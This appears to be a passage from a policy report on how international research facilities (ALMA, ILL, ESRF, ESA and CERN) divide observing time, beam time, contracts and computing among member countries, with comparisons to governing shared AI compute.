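In May, ALMA (2026) announced a record number of proposals for Cycle 13. The table uses the main-array requests from the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 13 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2026). The table's last column shows how the 4,300 hours would divide if each region got time in proportion to what its astronomers requested.

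| Region of lead investigator | Hours requested | Hours reserved | Oversubscription | Hours in proportion to requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 14,753 | 1,451 | 10.2 | 1,693 |
| North America | 11,165 | 1,451 | 7.7 | 1,281 |
| East Asia | 7,799 | 968 | 8.1 | 895 |
| Chile | 2,233 | 430 | 5.2 | 256 |
| Elsewhere | 1,523 | none | n/a | 175 |
| All | 37,474 | 4,300 | 8.7 | 4,300 |

Europe's share is 242 hours smaller than it would be if hours were divided in proportion to requests, and Chile's is 174 hours larger. If proposals from every region are equally good and similar in size, Europe's hours cover roughly the best tenth of its proposals, and Chile's cover nearly the best fifth. A European proposal that ranks above 85 percent of the others would then miss grades A and B, while a Chilean one that ranks above 82 percent would receive one of those grades. The European proposal might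 still get a grade C and be observed if the schedule has a gap.

Success rates differ moderately between regions. In Cycle 12, Chilean-led teams won grade A or B time for 19 percent of the hours they requested, compared with 12 percent for European-led teams. The gap will probably widen in Cycle 13, because European requests grew by 31 percent while Chilean requests fell by 9 percent. Europe was already more oversubscribed in Cycle 12, at 7.8 against 5.7 for Chile, according to the Joint ALMA Observatory's *Cycle 12 Proposal Submission Statistics* (2025). It was also the most oversubscribed of the three large regions in Cycle 10, at 8.4 against 6.4 for North America and 6.2 for East Asia, according to Allegro's *ALMA Cycle 10 Statistics*.

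Reviewers rank some regions' proposals higher than others, so we should not assume that the proposals are equally good. Carpenter and Corvillón analysed more than 20,000 ALMA proposals and found that European and North American proposals ranked above average under both panels and distributed review, while proposals from Chile, East Asia and outside the partnership ranked below average. The best fifth of Chile's proposals therefore reaches further down the overall list than the calculation above implies. Selection on merit alone would probably give Europe even more than 1,693 hours.

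Some of the difference in rankings might come from bias. Corvillón warns reviewers not to judge the writing instead of the science, a mistake that could particularly hurt people writing in a second language. East Asian proposals have ranked better under distributed review than under panels. But ALMA began hiding applicants' identities when it changed the reviewers, so Carpenter and Corvillón cannot separate the two effects. The improvement also did not appear until the second round of the new system.

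Reviewers favouring their own region looks like a weaker explanation. The old panels aimed for about 34 percent European reviewers, and the figure has been between 37 and 41 percent since the switch to distributed review, but European proposals did no better after the switch and may have done slightly worse. If reviewers have some remaining bias against Chilean or East Asian proposals, the fixed shares partly make up for it.

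### What the partners get for the cost

The regional shares don't shift very much observing time. If applicants from outside the four regions won 175 hours, in proportion to their requests, the regions would have to supply those hours. Europe would end up with about 300 hours fewer than its requests would earn, and the other three regions would gain those 300 hours between them, which is 7 percent of the year's observing time. The true figure is probably somewhat higher because European proposals also rank better than average.

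The scientific loss is probably smaller than the loss in hours. The proposals that change places are mostly near a cut-off, where reviewers are unreliable. At ALMA, about a quarter of proposals receive both the best and the worst possible rank from different reviewers. Many of the European teams that lose out would also have lost with different reviewers. Chile receives requests for more than five hours for each hour it can allocate, so it does not have to accept poor proposals to fill its time.

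In exchange, each partner knows in advance roughly what its money will buy. In Cycle 12, every region's portion of grade A and B time on the main array was within about one percentage point of its share. On the smaller 7-metre array, where the shares are not enforced, North American teams made 33 percent of the requests, measured in hours, and won 44 percent of the grade A and B time, while European teams made 32 percent of the requests and won 21 percent. These figures give only a rough indication of what merit selection alone would produce, since many projects use both arrays and the shares on the main one affect which of those projects go ahead. But a funder that had paid for a third of a telescope might find a result like Europe's hard to explain at home.

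Fixed shares also remove one reason to inflate requests. Unlike a field of astronomy on Webb, an ALMA region cannot increase its share by asking for more hours, so a government gains no time for its astronomers by encouraging more applications. Teams still compete with others from their own region, and demand has kept growing.

The guarantee may have made it easier for the partners to give up control over who reviews proposals, because a region that already knows how many hours it will get has less reason to worry about who does the ranking. ALMA used to choose panel members roughly in proportion to the regional shares, with a target of 10 percent from Chile. Distributed review doesn't balance reviewers by region, and Chileans have made up only 3 to 6 percent of them.

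### Can a partner refuse the result?

ALMA's director approves the ranking and the grades, then representatives of Europe, North America, East Asia and Chile give final approval. For Webb, STScI's director makes the final decision. ALMA has a similar process for new equipment: the director proposes a programme, a council of directors is asked to concur, and the ALMA board then approves it.

There seems to be no public record of a region refusing to approve the observing queue. A refusal may still have happened, because ALMA publishes the titles, abstracts and investigators of its high-priority projects but no account of the regions' deliberations. Its guide to the review gives no grounds on which a representative may object and no procedure for settling an objection.

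Judging by the timetable, approval seems close to a formality. In 2026, the panel for large programmes was due to finish meeting on 26 June and applicants were due to hear in August, so staff had only a few weeks to build the queue and obtain both approvals. That would leave little time for negotiation, and the regions have little to negotiate about by then because the queue already gives each of them its hours. Disappointed applicants cannot use the final approval as an appeal either, because ALMA treats the outcome as final. They can ask for an explanation of their reviews, but this never changes the grade.

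A refusal would make most sense if a government objected to a particular project, regardless of whose hours it used. Astronomy rarely gives governments a reason to object. The lack of known refusals therefore shows that the regions accept expert rankings when their shares are secure and the individual projects do not threaten them. It is much weaker evidence of how they would use the power to refuse projects with military or commercial value.

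### Paying for a site and for instruments with telescope time

Chile receives its 10 percent host share because of its geography. Water vapour absorbs much of the radiation that ALMA observes, so the dishes need a very high and dry site, and the Atacama Desert has some of the best in the world. The share is easiest to understand as observing time given in return for the site. If the three other regions divided Chile's hours in the same 3:3:2 ratio as their own, Europe and North America would each gain about 161 hours a year and East Asia about 108.

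Chile has similar agreements with other foreign observatories and usually receives about a tenth of the observing time. Besides this time, it receives support for local projects through a joint committee with ESO, and ESO (2026) has announced the winners of this year's national call. ALMA lists a development fund for Chilean astronomy among its local programmes. A country with a less unusual site would have a weaker bargaining position, because the partners could more easily build elsewhere.

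ALMA now also has a way to exchange observing time for equipment. Under a policy introduced in March 2026, ESO can promise part of Europe's share to teams that make in-kind contributions to new capabilities for the telescope. ESO's council must approve the promise, and NSF and NINS must consent in writing, even though the hours come from Europe's share.

Reviewers rank proposals for these guaranteed hours with all the others. The team submits them in the ordinary round, under a leader at a European institution, and may not reveal in the text that it has a guarantee. Staff first fill the grade A time with the highest-ranked proposals of every kind. If a guaranteed proposal is not selected then but meets the minimum rank that ALMA requires of everyone, it is considered first in the next stage and receives grade A. A proposal below the minimum gets no time. ALMA also limits guaranteed time to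 10 percent of Europe's share, or about 145 hours a year.

The value of the guarantee depends on where ALMA sets the minimum rank. If the minimum is low, a builder can be fairly sure of getting the promised hours, and European teams with better proposals will lose some hours. If it is high, the guarantee adds little to what a good proposal could have won without it, and ESO may find it harder to attract teams willing to build instruments in return for time.

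## Neutron and X-ray sources and the European Space Agency: what a national contribution buys

Chile receives observing time because it supplies ALMA's site, but France paid extra to host a shared facility. Eleven European countries agreed in 1988 to build the European Synchrotron Radiation Facility (ESRF), an X-ray source in Grenoble. France provided the land free and agreed to pay about a third of the construction cost, including a "site premium" of 10 percentage points, according to ESRF's *Consolidated text of the Convention of 16 December 1988* (2014). An X-ray source could go in many cities, and its host gains jobs and visiting scientists.

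Members of the ESRF, the neighbouring Institut Laue-Langevin (ILL) and ESA expect a fair return on what they pay. The two Grenoble laboratories provide it mainly as time for experiments, and ESA as contracts for companies in the countries that pay.

### How the ILL adjusts a ranking for nationality

The ILL runs a nuclear reactor that produces neutron beams, which scientists use to study how atoms are arranged and how they move inside materials. Its 2025 budget was €104 million. France, Germany and the United Kingdom paid 68 percent and ten smaller partners, called Scientific Members, paid 24 percent, according to ILL's *Annual report 2025*.

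Membership affects who may compete for time. ILL's *Your standard proposal* requires at least two-thirds of the scientists on an ordinary proposal, not counting ILL staff, to work in member countries. Panels still review proposals that don't meet this requirement, but these can receive only director's discretionary time, and only if they are exceptional.

The panels consist mainly of outside scientists and meet twice a year. According to the ILL's *Subcommittee Chairperson Terms of reference* (2026), every member grades each proposal from 1 to 10, and one or two referees report on it in detail. Proposals graded above 7 get an A and receive time, while those at 4 or below get a C and receive none. The rest get a B, and the panel ranks them separately for each instrument and gives them time in that order until it runs out. The ILL asks panels to give A proposals no more than about 70 percent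 of the available time, so that they do not grade nearly everything A.

The ILL's managers then adjust the result for national balance, which typically affects 5 to 10 percent of the allocated time. Few facilities publish such a figure. The ILL's is similar to the roughly 7 percent of observing time that ALMA's regional shares appear to move, although the two figures measure slightly different things. If the managers leave the A proposals alone and B proposals have 30 percent of the time, the adjustment reassigns between a sixth and a third of the B time. As at ALMA, the scientific loss is probably small, but the adjustment matters to a scientist with a good B proposal whose country has already had its share.

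The ILL's managers have a practical reason to look after national balance, because Scientific Members join under fixed-term contracts. In 2025 the ILL began a study of its impact, partly to support extending those contracts to 2033.

A country can also get time by helping to run an instrument. On ten of the 43 instruments in the round that closes in February 2027, outside research groups distribute half the time through their own calls, which may be open only to scientists from participating countries. If all the instruments offered similar amounts of time, this would be about 12 percent of the total, more than the managers usually reallocate to balance time between countries.

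The ILL sometimes gives access before it receives the money. Neutrons Canada's *Institut Laue-Langevin* tells Canadian scientists they will get time in proportion to an investment Canada has yet to make. In the meantime, the ILL treats their proposals like those from member countries.

### Lasting imbalance at the ESRF

The ESRF sends electrons around a large ring, where they give off intense X-rays that reveal the structure of samples such as proteins and metals. Panels of outside experts grade proposals from 0 to 5.5 and rank them. ESRF's *Proposal Review* lists country balance as an additional criterion, meant to give the funding partners a fair scientific return.

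The convention allows a correction only when there is a "lasting and significant imbalance" between a country's use of the facility and its contribution. The council of member governments may then limit that country's use, unless the governments agree to change the contribution rates. A country whose scientists do unusually well can therefore expect to pay more or use less. The convention does not guarantee a minimum amount of use to a country whose scientists do badly.

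Germany and Italy tended to receive less time than they paid for, while the United Kingdom, Spain and the Nordic countries received more, according to NordForsk's *Evaluation of NORDSYNC and Nordic membership of the ESRF* (2012), a review for the Nordic countries' joint research funding body. These imbalances appeared early and lasted. Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, which share a single membership called Nordsync, paid 4 percent of the budget and won about 6 percent of the time.

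Since the council responded in 2004, the ESRF has allocated 80 percent of the time on merit alone. For the other 20 percent, a formula combines the panels' grades with a preference for countries that have used less than their share. The ESRF believes that this has caused no significant loss of quality, because peer review is too uncertain to separate proposals with similar grades. The ESRF is judging its own policy, but Patat's results at ESO make its explanation plausible.

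The council also agreed to charge members for heavy overuse, which it defined as use more than about an eighth above a member's share. For the Nordic countries the threshold was 4.5 percent. They received 5.9 percent of the time in 2009, and in 2011 they paid €541,000 for the excess in addition to their regular €3.47 million. The two payments together correspond to a share of about 4.6 percent, so the extra time cost them much less per hour than their ordinary time. Spain chose not to pay for overuse, and the ESRF limited Spanish scientists to 4 percent.

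In 2010, the United Kingdom and Italy wanted to pay less toward the ESRF. The council let them do so for three years, which cut the facility's spending by 6 percent, and all the members renewed their long-term commitment, as ESRF announced at the time. In exchange for the lower payments, the council capped the share of beam time at 10.32 percent for scientists from the United Kingdom and 13.41 percent for those from Italy.

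Scientists whom NordForsk interviewed thought it fair to favour countries that had used too little, but they disliked the caps because they feared that a good researcher in a capped country would become a less attractive partner for teams elsewhere. The caps turned out to be close to the permanent contribution rates. The 2014 text of the convention sets the British contribution to running costs at 10.5 percent and the Italian at 13.2 percent, and raises the Nordic contribution to 5 percent. The members therefore seem to have dealt with much of the imbalance by changing what each country pays, as the convention allows.

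The Nordic countries go further among themselves. Since 2008 they have divided their joint bill according to how much each country used the ESRF over an earlier three-year period. This reverses fair return, which normally adjusts what a country gets to match what it pays. Each experiment's shifts are divided among countries in proportion to the number of institutions involved from each. If two Danish laboratories, one Swedish and one French share an ordinary experiment of 12 eight-hour shifts, six shifts count as Denmark's use and three as Sweden's. Norway's part of the bill rose from 14 percent to 25.6 percent when the new method began, then fell to 18.6 percent three years later.

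Governments can check all this in detail, because every June ESRF sends the national delegations a list of proposals with their titles, the scientists' names and employers, and the time each team requested and received. The delegations agree not to pass the list on for any use that could harm the scientists. The list leaves out companies' confidential research. A similar list of AI workloads would be much more sensitive, because it would consist mainly of companies' plans.

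### Quotas, floors and corrections

Suppose a country pays 10 percent of a facility's budget. The table shows what share of time its scientists would receive under three kinds of rule if merit alone would give them 6 or 14 percent.

| Rule | Merit alone gives 6% | Merit alone gives 14% |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed quota of 10% (as at ALMA) | 10% | 10% |
| Floor of 10% (the kind of guarantee ESA has on Webb) | 10% | 14% |
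| Correction for lasting imbalance (as at the ESRF) | 6% at first, then a preference for its proposals | 14% at first, then a higher payment or a limit |

If every member is to have a floor, each floor has to be lower than that member's contribution. Floors equal to contributions would add up to 100 percent and work exactly like quotas.

Correcting only a lasting imbalance leaves the ranking in any single round intact and gives a weak country time to train more users, but somebody must decide when an imbalance has lasted long enough. At the ESRF, according to NordForsk, decisions on sharing time need the support of members holding two-thirds of the capital, with no more than half of the members against. No member holds enough capital to block such a decision alone, so a country cannot veto a correction aimed at its own scientists.

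### Russia's membership after 2022

Russia signed up to the ESRF in June 2014 with a 6 percent share. Since 2012, according to the ESRF, its scientists had been able to compete on the same terms as those of other partners. The accession took effect only in March 2018 (Dutch Treaty Database, *Protocol of accession of the Government of the Russian Federation*).

Soon after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the ESRF stopped visits from Russian laboratories. On 4 March it emailed a Russian team that was due to use the X-rays in April, citing the European Union's closure of its airspace to Russian flights and offering to look into running the experiment remotely (ESRF, 2022). The restriction depended on where people worked, so Russians at laboratories in other countries could still come.

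The ESRF council held an extraordinary meeting later that month, and Russia declined to take part. The other members condemned the invasion and suspended new collaborations with Russian institutes, invitations to Russian organisations to join advisory bodies, and the ESRF's participation in Russian events. The statement by ESRF (2022) does not mention Russia's membership or its scientists' right to apply for time.

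The other members would have found it hard to remove Russia. The convention has no article on suspending or expelling a member. NordForsk reports that any change in the number of members needs a council decision with no votes against, so Russia could probably have blocked its own removal.

Leaving voluntarily is also slow. A member must give three years' notice, and its withdrawal takes effect only at the end of a fixed three-year period. If Russia had given notice the day after the invasion, it would have remained a member until 31 December 2025. The governments would also have had to agree beforehand on the terms of its departure, including its share of the eventual cost of dismantling the facility.

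In May 2026, ESRF's *Members and associates* still listed Russia with 6 percent, and the Dutch database shows no withdrawal. There seems to be no public statement on whether Russia still pays or how much time its laboratories receive. Russia may therefore still be formally a member while its scientists get little from the facility.

Laboratories where Russia was not a member went further. In March 2022, DESY, a German national laboratory with its own X-ray source, barred everyone affiliated with a Russian or Belarusian institution. It did so after the German research ministry told the country's institutes to suspend cooperation, according to KTH's *DESY facilities restrict access to state institutions in Russia and Belarus* (2022). Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) reports that CERN, where Russia had been only an observer, ended its collaboration with Russian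 institutes in November 2024, when an agreement expired.

Germany pays 24 percent of the ESRF's running costs, but it could not apply its national policy there by ministerial directive. Governments that pool a facility with a rival and want to be able to suspend the rival's membership would need to put that power in the founding treaty. The rival might then refuse to join, or insist on the same power over them.

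### ESA's return in contracts

ESA spends most of its members' money building satellites, rockets and other equipment. Many of the benefits, such as better weather forecasts, also reach countries that did not pay, so contracts are the return a government can most easily show its taxpayers.

The ESA convention of 1975 measures this return with a ratio:

return coefficient = a country's share of the weighted value of contracts ÷ its share of the funding

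A coefficient of 1 means that a country's companies won the share of the work that the country paid for. The weights reflect how technologically interesting the work is, so a contract to design a sensor would count for more than a construction contract of the same price.

Germany pledged about €5.1 billion, or 23 percent, of the roughly €22.1 billion that ESA's members promised in November 2025, according to DLR's *Germany invests 5.4 billion euros in the future of European space* (2025). If ESA then placed contracts with a weighted value of €10 billion and German companies won €2.07 billion of them, or 20.7 percent, Germany's coefficient would be 20.7 ÷ 23, or 0.90. German companies would need another €230 million of work to bring the coefficient to 1.

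A small member that pays 1 percent and whose companies win €80 million has a coefficient of 0.8. An extra contract worth €20 million would raise that to 1, but would raise Germany's coefficient only from 0.90 to about 0.91. ESA can therefore make up a small member's shortfall with little spending, but it may struggle to find suitable work, because a small country has few companies that can build spacecraft parts.

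The convention requires a minimum coefficient, which ESA's council may set at 0.8 or higher. ESA checks whether countries meet it using contracts accumulated over several years, so a country can fall below it temporarily. If a country seems likely to finish below the minimum, the director general must propose a remedy.

If all contracts go to members, a minimum of 0.8 ties at least 80 percent of the contract value to what countries pay. At most 20 percent can then be awarded by competition regardless of country, and less if the minimum is higher. The ESRF reverses these proportions for X-ray time, allocating 80 percent on merit alone and leaving 20 percent available to correct imbalances.

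Other organisations also try to spread contracts among their members, but more loosely. Under the convention of the SKA Observatory, which is building radio telescopes in Australia and South Africa, a member's contracts need only "broadly" reflect its contribution (Government of Canada, 2024). At the ESRF, a member can ask the council to consider measures if the imbalance is significant. In the early years, the ESRF's coefficients ranged from 0.3 for Spain to between 1.1 and 1.3 for Switzerland, the United Kingdom and France. NordForsk's later figures for Nordic companies, mostly for three-year periods between 1996 and 2008, range from 0.17 to 0.63.

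### Is fair return worth its cost?

In his 2024 report on European competitiveness for the European Commission, Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, argued that ESA's rule fragments the supply chain and duplicates capacity in small markets, and that the money often does not go to the most competitive companies. He recommended phasing the rule out and awarding contracts by open competition.

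A satellite builder with a reliable supplier of fuel tanks may have to order them from another country because ESA owes that country work, then test the tanks again and pay for a second production line. The Grenoble laboratories avoid this kind of cost. When the ILL moves a few days from one country's team to another's, the reactor and the instrument stay the same. The cost at ESA is also harder to measure, because nobody sees the bids that companies would have made under open competition.

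The main argument for the rule is that governments might pay less without it. They decide how much to put into most of ESA's programmes, so a dissatisfied government can cut its contribution without leaving. Without the rule, smaller members would have the most reason to cut, since much of the work would probably go to large companies in France, Germany and Italy. The rule can also give a new company its first space contract, and some of these companies may later compete without help.

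ESA's members pledged a record €22.3 billion in November 2025, while the return rule was still in the convention (ESA, 2025). This fits the idea that the rule keeps them paying, but they had other reasons to spend more. ESA's director general, Aschbacher, writes in *Results of the ESA Ministerial Council Meeting 2025* that the record sum reflects Europe's wish for autonomy in space.

The Nordic countries' experience at the ESRF suggests that governments will accept a poor return in contracts if they get something else they value. Their companies won much less work than the countries had paid for, but their scientists received about 50% more machine time than their share. The countries stayed and later paid more. ESA would find it harder to offer such a trade because it has no comparable machine time.

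ESA's managers have promoted a reform called "fair contribution", in which companies compete first and governments then adjust their payments to match the work their companies have won. ESA followed a similar order in its European Launcher Challenge, which supports new rockets. It preselected five companies in July 2025, and governments decided in November how much to contribute. They mostly backed companies from their own countries, so the programme did not show whether a government would pay more when another country's choice of supplier brought work to its own companies.

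Fair contribution would let the best bidder win without leaving any country with a poor return, but it would make national budgets less predictable. The Nordic countries accept this uncertainty at the ESRF, where the sums are small. At the 2011 level of contributions, the increase in Norway's share came to about €400,000 a year. An ESA member whose companies did unexpectedly well could have to contribute tens of millions more.

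## CERN: experiments and computing chosen by scientists, partners chosen by governments

Each member country pays CERN according to its national income, and pays nothing extra if its physicists use the accelerators heavily. CERN does not promise any member machine time in proportion to its contribution. Scientists choose the experiments, and a separate group of experts checks how much computing the largest ones need. Governments decide which countries may take part, and in 2024 they ended CERN's cooperation with Russia.

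### What the Council decides

The member governments control CERN through a Council, to which each sends up to two delegates. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), every member has one vote, however much it pays. The Council decides most questions by simple majority, but a major new accelerator needs the support of two-thirds of all members, and admitting a new country needs the support of every existing member. A government that owes more than about two years of contributions loses its vote unless the Council makes an exception.

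Every three years the Council sets the contributions, using each country's average income over the latest three years with available statistics. It may cap any one country's percentage and reduce a poorer country's contribution. A member with 10 percent of the combined income would normally pay about 10 percent of the budget, even if its physicists ran no experiments. At the ESRF, by contrast, a country that uses the facility heavily may have to pay more.

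The convention is also meant to protect the staff from political pressure. The Council appoints the director-general, but neither the director-general nor the staff may take instructions from any government, and the member states promise not to influence them.

### From a proposal to the beam

CERN runs a chain of accelerators. The largest, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), collides protons in a 27-kilometre ring. Older machines feed the LHC and also supply beams to smaller experiments. Physicists who want to use these beams apply to a committee of scientists. One committee, the SPSC, handles experiments at the older PS and SPS accelerators. Another, the INTC, handles experiments at a neutron source and at ISOLDE, which fires protons at a target to make rare, short-lived atomic nuclei.

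A team that wants to measure one of these nuclei at ISOLDE writes a proposal that explains the scientific question and requests a number of eight-hour shifts. The team presents the proposal to the INTC in an open session, and the committee then discusses it in private. For the May 2026 round, CERN scheduled the two sessions on consecutive days. If the committee supports the proposal, it recommends an amount of beam time to the Research Board, which the director-general leads. The chairs of the INTC, the SPSC and the LHC Experiments Committee (LHCC) attend the board's meetings, so the board can question someone who heard the scientific discussion.

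For the last round of 2026, CERN scheduled the INTC to meet on 4 and 5 November and the Research Board on 2 December. A team could have its answer within a month of the INTC meeting, though it may wait much longer for its beam. CERN planned to begin a long shutdown of the LHC for upgrades on 29 June 2026, and related accelerators are also due to stop, according to *第62回 LHC RRB 報告* (2026), notes on a CERN meeting that April by the Japanese accelerator laboratory KEK.

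As with the Webb telescope, scientists advise and a director decides. Unlike ALMA's regional representatives, CERN's Council does not approve individual proposals.

CERN seems to have no national quotas. The convention's articles on membership and contributions don't entitle any country to beam time in return for its money. Access isn't limited to member countries either. ATLAS, the biggest LHC experiment, has 6,014 active members from 176 institutions in 40 countries, according to KEK, while CERN has only about two dozen member countries.

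CERN can do without quotas partly because physicists don't have to take turns using the LHC. Four large experiments (ALICE, ATLAS, CMS and LHCb) stand at different points on the ring and can record collisions at the same time. Instead of applying for time, physicists get access to the data by working at an institute that has joined one of these collaborations, and one physicist's analysis doesn't reduce the data available to others.

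The LHC's running time is still limited, but the conflicts over it are between kinds of physics. ALICE mainly studies collisions between lead nuclei, which the LHC produces for only a few weeks a year. By spring 2024, CERN planned about five and a half weeks of lead collisions over the whole third running period, instead of the eight ALICE had expected. The loss fell on ALICE rather than on any particular country, since every large experiment has members from many countries.

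### How the LHC experiments get their computing

After recording collisions, the experiments must reconstruct what happened in each one, store the results and compare them with huge numbers of simulated collisions. They do this on the Worldwide LHC Computing Grid (WLCG), which has 167 sites in 42 countries and more than a million processor cores, according to CIEMAT, a Spanish research centre. CERN supplies part of the capacity, and national computing centres supply most of it.

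Allocating this computing is the closest parallel at CERN to reviewing AI workloads, because experts examine requests for limited capacity that belongs to many owners. The experiment teams state their needs. The Computing Resources Scrutiny Group examines them and advises the Resources Review Board, which is made up of the funding agencies. Countries then pledge capacity.

The review for 2025 started more than a year earlier, because centres need about a year to buy equipment. *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group* (Allton, Christakoglou and colleagues, 2024) is an insiders' account of the process. By 13 February 2024, the four experiments had reported what they used in 2023, what they expected to use in 2024 and what they wanted for 2025. Small teams of referees sent written questions and then met each experiment's representatives. One team examined both ATLAS and CMS, so that two experiments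 with similar aims would face the same standard. The whole group then agreed its recommendations, finished its report on 8 April and presented it to the funding agencies two weeks later.

The LHCC and the Research Board have already approved each experiment's programme, so the referees assess only how much computing it requires. They have good evidence of past use from the grid's own usage records. They sometimes check the experiments' figures against these records and have found the figures accurate.

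LHCb's request for tape, which experiments use for long-term storage, shows how such a check can work. LHCb expected the LHC to collide protons for 6.3 million seconds in 2025 and planned to save about 10 gigabytes of data a second, or 63 petabytes in total (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). LHCb keeps two copies, so it needed 126 petabytes of tape for the new data. Its estimates of processing time were less certain because they relied on the detector's earlier performance and on software improvements that LHCb still expected to make.

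An AI developer's needs would be harder to check. The LHC's schedule and the detector's data rate largely determine how much LHCb will record, but nothing comparable determines how large a new AI model should be. A developer can almost always find a use for more chips. Reviewers could check whether a planned training run needs the requested number of chips, but someone would first have to decide that a model of that size was worth training.

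### Requests, recommendations and pledges

The table shows processing power in thousands of HS23 units, using figures from Allton and colleagues. HS23 is a benchmark on which a recent processor core scores about 10.

| Experiment | Recommended for 2024 | Pledged for 2024 | Requested for 2025 | Recommended for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALICE | 1,880 | 1,781 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| ATLAS | 4,304 | 4,524 | 4,733 | 4,733 |
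| CMS | 3,510 | 3,484 | 4,180 | 4,180 |
| LHCb | 1,115 | 1,110 | 1,779 | 1,779 |
| All | 10,809 | 10,899 | 12,792 | 12,792 |

The group recommended everything the experiments requested for 2025, although they wanted 18 percent more processing, 20 percent more disk space and 27 percent more tape than in the previous year (Sinervo 2024, *Computing Resources Scrutiny Group Report*). Full approval could mean that the referees were lenient, or that the experiments had already settled the difficult points with them, since the group first reviews each year's requests in the preceding autumn. CMS's final request for 2025 was close to the preliminary one it had shown the group six months earlier.

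After the group makes its recommendations, each country decides for itself what to pledge. For 2024, countries pledged about 1 percent more processing power than recommended overall, with 5 percent more for ATLAS and 5 percent less for ALICE. Disk pledges were 4 percent short overall and 10 percent short for LHCb. CERN itself pledged exactly what the group had recommended, so the differences came from the national centres.

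Spain provides about 5 percent of the computing that national centres supply to ATLAS, CMS and LHCb, according to CIEMAT. To keep that share in 2025, it would have to supply about 400,000 HS23 units, or roughly 40,000 recent cores. This capacity serves the experiments as a whole and does not reserve time for Spanish physicists. A country that pledges computing therefore helps cover the cost of a joint experiment, whereas a country that contributes to a telescope gets observing time for its own astronomers.

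The 2026 review was stricter. In April, WLCG's managers noted that the scrutiny group's draft report proposed no cuts for ATLAS or LHCb, but that CMS and ALICE were discussing possible cuts with the group, mostly to disk space and of about 10 petabytes. WLCG recorded in June that the Resources Review Board had then halved the increases in disk space for CMS and ALICE. In its general advice that spring, the scrutiny group asked experiments to manage unused data on their disks better and to monitor how much processing they waste on failed jobs. So the group does not approve every request, at least when it thinks an experiment could free up disk space instead of buying more.

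The grid still has little experience with GPUs, the chips developers use to train large AI models. Smirnova et al. (2026) report that no LHC experiment is ready to request or accept GPU pledges, although all four plan to use a mix of processors after the shutdown.

### What the scrutiny group can and cannot enforce

The scrutiny group advises on requests for computing but can't grant or refuse them. Under the agreement that created the process, quoted in *WLCG Resources* (Bird, 2017), the Resources Review Board approves the requests, and only funding agencies can vote there. If pledges don't cover the approved requests, the board asks countries for more. If a shortfall remains, the board refers it to the LHCC, which may require experiments to reduce their requests or rank them by priority. The scrutiny group points out shortfalls but is not supposed to negotiate with the institutions that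 own the computers.

Nobody can force a country to pledge, because LCG, the project that set up the grid, drafted the computing agreement as a document without legal force. The separate agreement on running the detectors is not legally binding either (CERN 2014, revised text), though in it the agencies recognise that an experiment depends on everyone keeping to the terms. Governments also avoid long commitments. The grid's managers originally tried to look three to five years ahead, but Bird called this impractical because the LHC's schedule was uncertain and the agencies would not discuss future budgets.

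The group's influence comes mainly from reviewing the same experiments every six months. In 2024 it found that ALICE's processors did useful work only 55 to 60 percent of the time on some major tasks. It still recommended ALICE's 2025 request, but asked ALICE to assign people to the problem and report on the causes. Experiments must respond to such points in their next submission. An experiment that ignored them could expect another review within months, in front of the agencies that pay for its computers.

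The funding agencies do not always accept an experiment managers' plan for spending money. At the April 2026 meetings, ATLAS proposed to set aside up to 2.4 million Swiss francs of its shared upgrade budget for unexpected problems. The agencies did not agree, so ATLAS was to return in October with a proposal based on new money, according to KEK.

Much of the grid's processing runs on capacity that countries have not pledged. In 2023, ATLAS used nearly twice the processing power pledged to it, and CMS used about 70 percent more. The extra came from spare capacity at national centres, supercomputers such as the European machine Vega and, to a small extent, Amazon and Google. The experiments used most of it to simulate more collisions. *Tackling the computing challenge* (Crépé-Renaudin, 2026) reports a similar pattern across the whole grid, with about 1.5 million cores in use and some 920,000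 pledged.

The scrutiny group welcomes this extra computing because it produces more physics without drawing on the pledged resources. Under a cap on AI training, the same freedom would let a developer whose request was cut buy time elsewhere and run the workload anyway, making the cap ineffective. Storage at CERN is closer to what a cap would need, because the experiments have had to fit their data into the disks and tapes that countries pledged. This may be one reason the 2026 cuts fell on disk space, where a reduction limits what an experiment can do.

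The people who run the grid are now reconsidering the system. In June 2026 the LHCC asked for concrete measures to narrow the gaps between what experiments need, what countries pledge and what centres install. A task force on planning and pledging met the same month and, according to WLCG, reached high-level agreement, "or at least, no strong disagreement", on most of its questions. It planned to bring a draft report to the Review Board in October.

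### A ban on military work and a duty to publish

CERN's founders wrote its convention during the early Cold War, when governments associated nuclear research with bombs. Article II says the organisation "shall have no concern with work for military requirements" and requires it to publish the results of its work or otherwise make them generally available.

The article works mostly by limiting CERN's purpose. It gives no test for when research counts as military and sets up no body to inspect proposals, but it probably doesn't need to. The convention confines CERN to high-energy particles and closely related research, and results such as the mass of the Higgs boson have little military use. A government that wanted secret weapons research would also be unwise to conduct it among thousands of foreign researchers who expect to publish.

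The ban also applies only to CERN's own work. A university that does research for its country's defence ministry can still join an LHC experiment, as long as the experiment itself is not military. Under the convention, members agree to exchange scientific information, but they may withhold anything they consider it against their security interests to disclose.

Other institutions have made similar commitments. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses* (2025), with contributions by the physicist John Ellis and others, compares CERN's convention with a declaration by the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research (JINR), an international laboratory in Dubna, near Moscow. The declaration limits the use of JINR's results to peaceful purposes. Some German institutions have similar commitments, known as civil clauses. The law on Europe's shared supercomputers also refers to civilian use, though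 it allows for security and defence.

CERN's two rules, to publish its results and to do no military work, would be harder to combine at an AI facility. At CERN, publication supports the military ban because every member can see what the laboratory has learned and none gets a secret advantage. But anyone who obtained the parameters of a powerful AI model could adapt it for military use, so publishing them would give every army that ability. Keeping them secret would make it harder for members to check each other. If members trusted a group of inspectors, giving those inspectors access to the models could provide some of the reassurance that publication does.

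### The end of cooperation with Russia and Belarus

Russia was an observer at CERN, never a member, and had no vote, but its scientists had a long history there. CERN signed its first agreement with the Soviet Union in 1967 and made Russia an observer in 1991, as CERN's *Russian Federation* (2024) recounts. Russian institutes helped to build the LHC and its detectors. Some of the brass in the CMS detector came from more than a million old Soviet Navy shell casings, melted down and machined into parts.

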